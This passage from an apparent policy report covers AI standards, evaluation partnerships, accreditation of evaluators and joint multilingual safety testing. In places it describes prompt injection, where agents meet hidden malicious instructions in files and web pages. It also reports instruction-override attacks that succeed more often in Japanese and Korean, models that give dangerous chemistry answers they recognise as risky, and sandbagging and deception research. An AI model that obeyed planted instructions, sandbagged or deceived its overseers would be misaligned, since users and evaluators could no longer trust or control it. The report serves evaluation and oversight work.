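By then the EU had begun to postpone the duties themselves. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the delay was "not about backing down" and that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Negotiators agreed on new dates in May 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI became law on 8 July. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved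 from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies mainly to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking compliance. TRT World also mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. It is therefore hard to say how much shorter the delay would have been if the standards had been ready on time.

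The slow progress of two private organisations helped to delay the Act's duties, although the EU had other options. The duties could have applied without harmonised standards, which are voluntary, but companies would have had to interpret the Act for themselves. The European Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when standards are missing or inadequate. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to do so at that stage.

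If other standards also need a year from enquiry to legal effect, drafts that enter enquiry after December 2026 will not take legal effect by the new start date for the duties on stand-alone systems.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them, although the Act's duties for their developers already applied. For now, the Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

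The code is voluntary and works somewhat like a standard, since it translates legal duties into steps a company can take. Companies that sign the safety chapter set out how they will assess serious risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They must define and justify their own limits for acceptable risk, so the code contains few fixed pass marks.

The main legal difference is that following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer can use the code to explain how it complies, but the authorities do not have to presume that it does. This gives the Commission more freedom to question a company that has followed the code and still released a dangerous model. It also leaves developers less certain about what will satisfy the Commission.

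The code may have to serve for a long time. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and they took as long as EN 18286, they would gain legal effect in roughly mid-2030. Later requests could go faster now that the committee has experience, but even if the process took half as long, developers would release several generations of models before the standards took effect.

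### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international committee

Many companies had already turned to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. The standard was written by SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

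National standards bodies vote in SC 42 too, with one vote per participating country, so the United States and China have equal say. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO standards usually take about three years to develop.

European committees prefer to use international standards, and agreements between CEN and ISO let them adopt one in full. But the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. It found that the two systems differ fundamentally in their purposes and their concepts of risk. ISO's management standards broadly define risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that earns a lot from a discriminatory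 hiring tool might therefore rate the risk as low under the first definition and high under the second.

JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead, but the draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use the annex to see which of the required procedures they already have. The European and international standards bodies can also develop a standard together, as they are doing with ISO/IEC 24970, which covers how AI systems record their activity. EN 18286 reached the enquiry stage before the joint draft, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

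International committees such as SC 42 matter to government institutes because a test method they adopt could apply in many countries at once. Governments also compete economically through these committees, because a government that gets its own method adopted saves its companies the cost of switching to another. American leadership in these bodies is an explicit aim of NIST's agent initiative.

### Whether early standards entrench weak measures

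AISI's network attack test, The Last Ones, shows why some people want committees to wait before making a test a standard. A committee that had chosen this test in April 2026 as the official measure of a dangerous cyber ability would still have been collecting comments when the test stopped distinguishing between the best models. Once a weak measure is in contracts and laws, companies train staff and buy software to satisfy it, which gives them a reason to resist a better one.

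A standard can also narrow what counts as testing. NIST calls the subject of its testing draft "testing, evaluation, verification and validation". Hugging Face (2025) objected in its comments that AI evaluation also includes other work, such as exploratory testing and studies of real-world effects. If a standard left such work out, companies might stop paying for it.

Standards bodies say that their documents can change. NIST's zero drafts go through several rounds of comment, and a standards organisation can rewrite them afterwards. JTC 21 is to start work on the next version of its fast-tracked standards immediately after publication. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object if it thinks a harmonised standard does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

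This reply is convincing for drafts but less so for published standards. Under the fast-track rules, the committee could receive a valid criticism at enquiry, publish the standard anyway and leave the correction for later. In the meantime, companies that followed the faulty version would benefit from the presumption of conformity. A committee can easily promise a new version, but JTC 21 has already missed two deadlines.

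Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Phipps, a critic quoted by longform.social, said that NIST took two years to produce its Risk Management Framework and that generative AI had transformed the field in the meantime. He complained that NIST was now responding to AI agents with more requests for information and listening sessions. Without a standard, each company tests its models with its own method, and customers cannot compare the results.

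The most sensible course is to standardise the parts of testing that go out of date slowly. Even after today's tests are obsolete, evaluators will still need to state which version of a model they tested, how many attempts it had, what budget and tools it used and how uncertain the score is. A standard could require all this and refer to a separate list of current tests, which an institute could update every few months. NIST's two zero drafts, on documentation and a general framework for testing, are close to this approach. The weakness is that whoever maintains the list would gain much of the power, and most companies would want some say in that.

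### Who can afford to write standards

Writing a standard takes years of meetings. A large technology company can pay several employees to attend, while a small charity may struggle to send one person. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominate JTC 21. It also complained that the public cannot see the committee's minutes or find out whom its members represent.

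The Commission answered that industry has to be heavily involved, because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. It added that, according to a questionnaire JTC 21 launched in March 2025, more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission acknowledges that it has no official statistics on the subject, and the committee's member list does not show who employs each expert. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a person who attends every meeting and writes the text will probably shape it more than several who come occasionally.

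Public money pays for some participation by other groups. Each year the EU gives an average of €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. A separate programme, StandICT.eu, has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, according to the Commission. That is an average of less than €8,000 each, enough for travel and some working time but not for a full-time specialist.

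Funded participants have had real roles. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and for the draft on risk management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page lists one of the programme's fellows as a convenor for EN 18286. ANEC's experts helped with the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the Commission says ECOS seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions, and that the funded organisations still find the length and cost of the process difficult. They also struggle to contribute to international standards, so the balance may be worse in SC 42 than in Europe.

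NIST has tried to make it easier to take part. Anyone can comment on a zero draft by email, and organisations can offer to host listening sessions. This helps people influence the text early, when it is easiest to change. They may still lose that influence after NIST hands the draft to a private committee, where the people who can attend decide what stays in.

Money cannot solve the problem of secrecy. JTC 21's unfinished drafts are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and outsiders normally have to wait for the public enquiry or join through a national body to see them. The committee's code of conduct also restricts members from revealing who said what. Such rules can help experts speak frankly and compromise, but they also prevent the public from knowing whether a requirement was weakened because it was impractical or because it would have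 cost a large company money.

In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that standards with legal effect form part of EU law and that it must disclose them. EN 18286 has had legal effect since October 2026. But the Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members.

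On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing committee members' employers and clients would be an easy first step. It would let outsiders check the Commission's claim about who makes up most of the committee, without revealing any draft text.

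## Work with companies, universities and independent evaluators

A government institute cannot employ an expert on every poison, computer system and industrial machine. It gets much of that knowledge from companies, universities and independent evaluators (testing organisations that belong to neither a developer nor a government). The terms of these partnerships affect how much officials can trust the evidence, because many partners have a stake in the results.

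The table compares the four main forms. It leaves out agreements that mainly give an institute access to a developer's models.

| Form | What the institute gives | What partners give | Who controls the result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Meetings, a work plan and a route into official guidance | Expertise, data, models and staff time | The institute, which decides what to publish | Large members dominate, or little becomes public |
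| Joint research agreement | Knowledge of the risk, staff and facilities | Technical skill, staff and sometimes money | Whoever the agreement names | The partner also works for the companies whose models it tests |
| Grant programme | Money and advice | Ideas and research | Usually the researchers | Results come late or do not help officials |
| Contracted or accredited evaluation | A fee, or requirements that evaluators must meet | A test by outsiders | Usually the client who pays | The evaluator avoids upsetting a client |

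### The NIST consortium

NIST's consortium started work in early 2024 with about 200 partners, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Each member normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard American contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, models, data or products, as well as infrastructure for projects and space for workshops. It will probably review new applications twice a year, MeriTalk reported, and it accepts suitable applicants in the order they apply. This rule limits favouritism but does not balance the membership between large companies and small charities.

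In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and extended its purpose to AI measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also wants the group to promote the use of American AI. These aims can conflict if members find a serious flaw in a popular American model, because reporting it could discourage people from using the model. NIST's rule against evaluating or endorsing commercial products through the consortium reduces this risk.

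Six task groups do the work:

- The testing group helps to write NIST's zero draft on evaluation.
- The annotation group builds tools for judging conversations in NIST's ARIA programme.
- The measurement methods group identifies the most important open questions in the science of evaluation.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, so that intelligence analysts can use them with confidence.
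- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST has restarted, shares ways of measuring those risks.

In July 2026, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to resume "in earnest" the next month, so the consortium had probably been fairly quiet until then. NIST later announced plans for another group, Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. According to MeriTalk, organisations that build and test highly capable agents would use it to discuss how to respond to incidents. NIST has not set a deadline.

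The consortium may have become smaller. NIST still describes it on its website as having more than 280 members, but its member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190 names. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements, and some may have objected to the new aims or not finished the paperwork. Those on the list still have very different interests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are members, and so are the National Fair Housing Alliance, the World Privacy Forum and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

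NIST promises that the consortium's work will be "open and transparent", but its record so far is poor. In May, FedScoop reported that the agency had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing. The new rules may not improve this much. NIST says it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, but does not promise to publish it. Members may describe the consortium in public only by using a paragraph that NIST has written. They must send NIST any draft opinion article for clearance, and they may repost news about the consortium on social media only if NIST published it first.

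The approved paragraph has a sensible purpose, because a company might otherwise advertise its membership as official approval of its products. But a charity that thought a task group had ignored its objections would apparently also need permission to say so, so outsiders are unlikely to find out whether the large developers dominate the discussions.

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sets out categories for the tools that AI agents use. It was published in August 2025, seven months after a workshop with about 140 experts. One scheme sorts tools by purpose, according to whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. Another sorts them by whether the agent can only read information or can also change things, and by whether it works in a trusted environment or among untrusted material such as the open internet. An agent that controls a computer while reading untrusted pages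 is much riskier than one that only summarises web pages, because a page may contain hidden instructions and the agent has the means to carry them out.

The experts did not agree on a single scheme, and some wanted to combine several. The result is still useful because a shared vocabulary helps developers tell customers what an agent can do and helps researchers report flaws, but it is a modest product for a consortium of that size. Members also commented on the October 2026 incident practices before publication, so the group probably has more influence than its public output suggests. However, readers cannot tell which members changed what.

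### DualChem and joint research

A joint research agreement involves fewer people and has a more definite product. Scale and the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, announced one in February 2025. Scale knew how to build difficult tests, and the government knew more about the risks and could bring experts together. FedScoop reported that the government chose to start with chemistry. The first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later.

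DualChem's 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design, synthesis methods and information handling. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their purpose is ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale says earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which developers can train a model to recognise and refuse.

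Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. How they handled risk was probably a more important finding than their accuracy. The models often differed from human experts on how serious a question's possible misuse was, and when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more readily in the opposite case, but she found no such pattern.

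Most people who ask a dual-use question are probably students or working chemists, so answering is often the right decision and a high answer rate is not a failure in itself. It is more worrying that recognising dangerous chemistry did not usually lead the models to refuse. This suggests that a developer could not make them safer just by teaching them to recognise it.

Sehwag also said that the researchers wanted to study how much uplift novices could get. A set of questions can provide only indirect evidence of this, unlike a trial such as Active Site's, which tested novices. All the published results come from Scale. Outside chemists cannot check the questions because they are secret, although CAISSI could publish its own analysis.

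In this type of partnership, American law lets the federal side contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but no money. The partner can usually own what its employees invent, while the government keeps a licence to use it. It is unclear how Scale and CAISI divided the rights to DualChem and its secret questions.

### When a partner also works for developers

Scale builds testing infrastructure for governments and private companies. In June 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. A company in this position may know the answers to a government's secret test while helping customers improve the kind of model the test measures.

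An employee who had worked on DualChem might later write chemistry exercises for a developer and unintentionally cover much of the same material. The developer's next model would then score higher on the test than its general knowledge of chemistry warranted. A testing company may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a large customer, and it can profit from convincing officials that they need more tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any subject the government cares about. There is no public evidence that any of these interests affected DualChem.

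An institute could avoid the problem by refusing to work with any company that serves developers, but it would lose access to many of the people who can write a hard test for a frontier model. They work for such companies because developers are the main customers for that skill. Limiting the damage is more realistic. CAISSI could keep the only complete copy of the questions and run the models itself. Scale could disclose which of the companies it tests are customers or shareholders, and separate the staff who write government tests from the staff who help train models. Independent chemists with security clearance could check a sample of the answers. The public does not know how many of these protections the agreement contains.

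AISI has similar partnerships. In February 2026 it began working with ElevenLabs, which makes software that generates realistic voices, on the security and social effects of such systems. ElevenLabs is likely to know more than any university about how people misuse its voices. It also has a commercial interest in the findings, so AISI would be wise to agree with the company before work starts that it can publish unfavourable results.

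### The Alignment Project and other grants

Joint research works well when an institute knows what it wants to build. AISI pays outsiders to try many approaches to alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because nobody knows which approach will work. Its Alignment Project announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought the total funding to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. If all of that went to these projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each, enough to pay a small team for a year or two.

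The money comes from a coalition that includes public bodies, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. It is reasonable for companies to pay for research on a danger their own products create, and their contributions make the public money go further. But the companies may favour research that helps them sell their next model over research that might show that building it would be unwise. AISI could address much of this concern by publishing how much each funder gave and what role it had in choosing projects.

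It is too early to judge the project by its results. By November 2026, the first researchers had been public grantees for only nine months, and a university may need several months to hire someone. Even a good result may take years to affect a product, because a developer must first find that the method works on its largest models and is worth the expense.

AISI's other grants are smaller. In October 2024 it invited researchers from universities, companies and charities to apply for up to £200,000 each to study systemic safety, which concerns how well society copes with AI. It announced 20 awards the following April, worth at most £4 million in total. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for better agent scaffolds. A bounty generally rewards work that succeeds, so the institute risks less money than with a grant. Entrants take on more of the risk,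 which tends to put off people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

Grants give researchers more freedom than contracts do. Grantees can normally publish findings that are inconvenient for ministers, while contractors may need the client's permission. But an institute cannot require grantees to answer a particular question. If officials have to decide next month whether a model is safe to release, a contracted test will help them more than grant-funded research.

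### Independent evaluators

METR and Apollo Research can choose their research questions independently of governments. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Institutes benefit from such work even when they are not involved, because a result is more convincing when another team reaches it with different tasks. For example, METR's trend for software tasks supports AISI's estimate for cyber tasks.

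Independent evaluators can also keep publishing when a government body stops, as the US centre did in 2026, and they can spend years on a subject that no minister has asked about. But most cannot test a model on secret information about weapons, and they too depend on developers for early access. A company can ignore a small non-profit more easily than it can withdraw access from the British government, which it would have to explain to journalists and possibly to Parliament.

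Other evaluators work for clients. AISI built its Zero Energy network with SpecterOps and ran a public competition with Gray Swan AI. An institute that pays for such work can specify the test and check the results. A developer that hires an evaluator can do the same, but it can also choose the evaluator, limit the questions and decide whether anyone sees the report. The evaluator knows it may lose the client if its report is harsh. A skilled and honest firm can withstand this pressure, but readers cannot easily identify such a firm from the published report alone.

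### The market for assurance

Governments hope private firms will do much of the routine testing. They call this assurance, meaning evidence that gives a buyer, insurer or regulator good reason to trust a system. Singapore has run pilots that bring together companies using AI and specialist testers. Such pilots are well suited to finding harms that depend on how a business uses a model. For example, a bank's chatbot may give customers the wrong interest rate because the bank connected it to an old database, and testing the model alone would not reveal the error.

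Britain set out its plans for the AI assurance industry in a 2025 roadmap and created an £11 million fund for new testing technologies. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy. The government calculated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. That would be very fast growth, and the government making the forecast wants the industry to succeed. A larger market would not necessarily produce better tests, because if buyers cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, many will choose whichever is cheaper.

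Demand for outside evaluators is growing for other reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an idea the European Commission is also studying. However, embedded evaluators might come to think like the company's staff, and if the company chooses them, it can replace them with less demanding evaluators.

In the same month, President Trump and technology executives agreed a voluntary accord that uses outside auditors to assess the safety of AI systems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Illinois has gone further and will require audits by law from 2028. The quality of auditors matters more when audits are mandatory, because a weak audit could help a company show that it had obeyed the law.

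### Who checks the evaluators

AI evaluators have no well-established accreditation system, so a company can hire almost anyone to evaluate its AI and call the result independent. In medical testing, a recognised body accredits laboratories by confirming that they are competent and impartial, so patients can rely on a blood test without inspecting the laboratory themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to oversee independent AI evaluation. Developers could opt in and pay fees to fund a system of accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for the auditors, oversee their firms and help new firms enter the market. It would also assign auditors to developers.

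The best part of the proposal is that the clearinghouse would assign the auditors. The federation cites financial auditing as a precedent, because an independent board under government oversight supervises the firms that audit American public companies. But those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the firms have a reason to please them. The clearinghouse would remove much of that incentive, since a developer could not rehire an auditor for being lenient or replace one for being strict.

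AISI and the US centre test models and do not work for the developers, so the federation goes too far when it says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies select. Its argument for private auditors is more persuasive. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so an agency might no longer be able to provide neutral technical oversight itself. It concludes that Congress should at least make sure agencies can supervise the private firms that provide it.

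The clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, however, because it would also be under government oversight. An administration that wanted a favourable audit would have to influence the choice of auditors or the standards they apply, which is harder than rewriting an agency's report but not impossible. Few firms can test a frontier model properly, and an auditor who is expert in network attacks may know nothing about biological viruses, so for some audits the clearinghouse might have only one or two candidates. Joining would also be voluntary for developers, so the least careful might stay out.

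The industry could also check itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House task force carrying out the September accord. Under the plan, he may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body would understand the technology and could act quickly. But companies would be writing the rules they had to follow, and the body would have little reason to approve an auditor that its largest members disliked.

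### An institute or a separate body

An institute such as AISI has advantages as an accreditor because its staff test frontier models themselves. They can tell whether an evaluator used too small a budget or overlooked an agent that cheated. They would also know when a method had gone out of date, perhaps years before a standards committee changed its text.

But AISI would have its own conflict of interest if it accredited evaluators. It publishes the testing software that many of them use and works with some of them on research. It might more readily approve firms that test models as it does, although evidence from a different method is often more valuable. A rejected firm could reasonably complain that a rival laboratory had judged it. Accreditation would also bring inspections, appeals and paperwork, which would take scientists away from testing.

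A separate accreditation body would have experience with that administrative work and would have no models to test. In Britain this would probably be the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits laboratories and inspectors in many other fields. But UKAS would need to learn how to recognise good AI testing. It would also need a written standard to judge firms against, and there is no agreed standard for testing frontier models. Without one, UKAS could confirm that a firm kept good records and avoided conflicts of interest, but could say much less about whether the firm's tests worked.

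Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. Public bodies would then have a reliable list of suppliers, and the certificate might help British firms win private work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

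This is the best available arrangement because it uses AISI's knowledge without making AISI the judge of individual firms. AISI could also set practical examinations by planting faults in a model, giving the same model to every firm that applied, and telling UKAS which firms found them. Measurement laboratories already check one another in a similar way, using samples whose contents only the organiser knows. AISI's 2025 auditing game on sandbagging used a related method.

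An examination would show that a firm can find faults like the planted ones, but not that it will look equally hard when a developer is paying. UKAS would therefore need to inspect real audits from time to time, including the records of what the developer asked the firm to change or leave out. Parliament and the press could then scrutinise UKAS and AISI, if both published their criteria and the reasons for their decisions. Because nobody checks the last body in such a chain, the public has to be able to see enough of its work to notice when it goes wrong.

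## Joint testing between countries

Institutes can also check one another's work. If two of them run the same test on the same model and get different scores, at least one can learn something about its method. A government without its own laboratory may also find a result easier to accept from several countries than from one, especially if the model's developer is based in that one country.

Joint testing can also assess things that a single institute cannot. Kenya's institute can judge whether a refusal makes sense in Kiswahili, which few testers in London or Washington could do. Partners can share the work too. In one exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and each institute that helped with scoring checked answers in one to three languages.

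### The international network

Most joint testing between countries happens in a network that started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list does not include India, which hosted a summit that month where the members planned to meet.

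In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. AISI called the change a "re-focus" on the group's long-term priorities, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name fits the members' earlier joint exercises, in which they mainly studied how to test models and only secondarily how safe the models were.

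The network has no binding powers, so it cannot make a member run a test or act on the result. As coordinator, Britain can organise meetings and drafts, but the other members decide what to contribute.

### Three exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of how institutes divide joint testing, found three published exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

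The second exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both of its strands. Every member except the United States took part in the language strand and in the July exercise.

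| | Languages, February 2025 | Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Hacking, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore, with Japan | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | United Kingdom, EU and Australia |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, unnamed | Two open-weight, unnamed |
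| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not compared |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, normally ten attempts at each |
| Scoring | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges | Whether the agent found the hidden text |

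### Safeguards in ten languages

The prompts in the language strand asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and theft of intellectual property, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

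The widest gaps came from attempts to override the model's instructions. In Japan's tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. South Korea's institute found 127 cases in which the Korean and English answers differed in substance. In 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean, and in 29 only in English. A developer who had tested only in English would have missed most of these failures.

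Part of the difference between languages came from the translations. One prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another asked for T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* without permission. The Canadian annotator who scored the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. A translator can fix the wording, but resolving the copyright question requires the institutes to agree on whose law the test assumes.

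One model replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and other replies were gibberish or had nothing to do with the question. Annotators often had to mark these replies as harmless because they were useless. A high safety score in a language the model barely knows is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards work in that language.

### How the choice of judge changes a score

The institutes also wanted to know whether an AI judge could replace human annotators, who are slow and expensive. In Japan's results, the AI judge rejected 41 of one model's 400 Japanese answers, while human annotators rejected 81, including all of those 41. The model therefore scored about 90% with the judge and 80% with the annotators. The second model scored about 97% with the judge and 93% with the annotators. A government relying on the AI judge would have seen a gap of 7.5 points between the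 models, while human annotators found a gap of almost 13.

Disagreements were most often about answers that started with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway. The judge often accepted these because of the warning. It was also sometimes inconsistent between languages. It rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb.

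The judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The real disagreement may have been larger, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer.

Human judgments were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. English and French annotators sometimes gave opposite verdicts on answers with nearly the same content. Several languages had only one annotator, and the reported results come from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues therefore call the findings indicative, and small differences between languages should carry little weight.

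### Agents, fraud and data leaks

In the July exercise, an agent could use simulated tools such as email and banking to complete a task. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. In the rest, the user's request was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed. If two contacts had the same name, for example, the agent could pass by asking which one the user meant.

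The larger, closed model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the smaller, open one passed 23%. These figures are lower than the chat scores in the earlier exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The pass rates also combine safety with competence. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks, which could count against them in the same way as helping a fraudster. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

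On the data-leak tasks, the open model's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which scored these answers, found that the agents often failed to complete the harmful task in Farsi because they were worse at using the tools, not because they were more cautious. The institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

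The AI judges had more trouble judging agents than chat. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges classified one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for the leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

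### What changed the hacking scores

In the hacking strand, the British, European and Australian teams first ran the same baseline tests and then varied the settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, because Cybench was much harder for both models than the other benchmark, Intercode. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. For example, when an agent lost its tool for running Python programs, it often ran Python from the command line instead, which used many more tokens.

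Temperature, the randomness setting, affected only one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the average Intercode score of the model labelled E fell by about 39%. Seah and colleagues write in their closing summary that the accuracy of the other model, F, fell, but their statistical analysis and detailed results point to E, so someone who read only the summary might adjust the wrong model.

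Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped, and both models had largely stopped improving before one million. AISI later found that stronger models kept improving at 50 million tokens, so the one-million figure does not apply to them. Seah and colleagues conclude from it that testers should find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model before the main test, and this advice is more durable.

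The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, probably because the test machine could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A stronger agent might have found a way around these faults, but the scores probably understate what these models could do.

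### Tests and agreements between two countries

Some joint work is easier for two institutes than for ten. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, before each model was released. Each institute used its own methods, and they published their results together. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested.

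Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the arrangement is still a useful example. Both institutes had access to an unreleased closed model, whereas none of the network's published exercises appears to have involved one. They also ran separate tests, so they were less likely to make the same scoring mistakes.

The two countries still test together, as they did with Kimi K3 in July 2026, though that model was already public.

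Britain and Australia made a bilateral agreement in May 2026. They had already worked together in the hacking strand, where Australia was one of only three members to run the models. Bilateral agreements suit confidential work because fewer people need to see the results. But an institute generally needs a company's permission to pass on a model the company has lent it, so Australia would probably still need its own arrangements with developers.

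### What the members agree on

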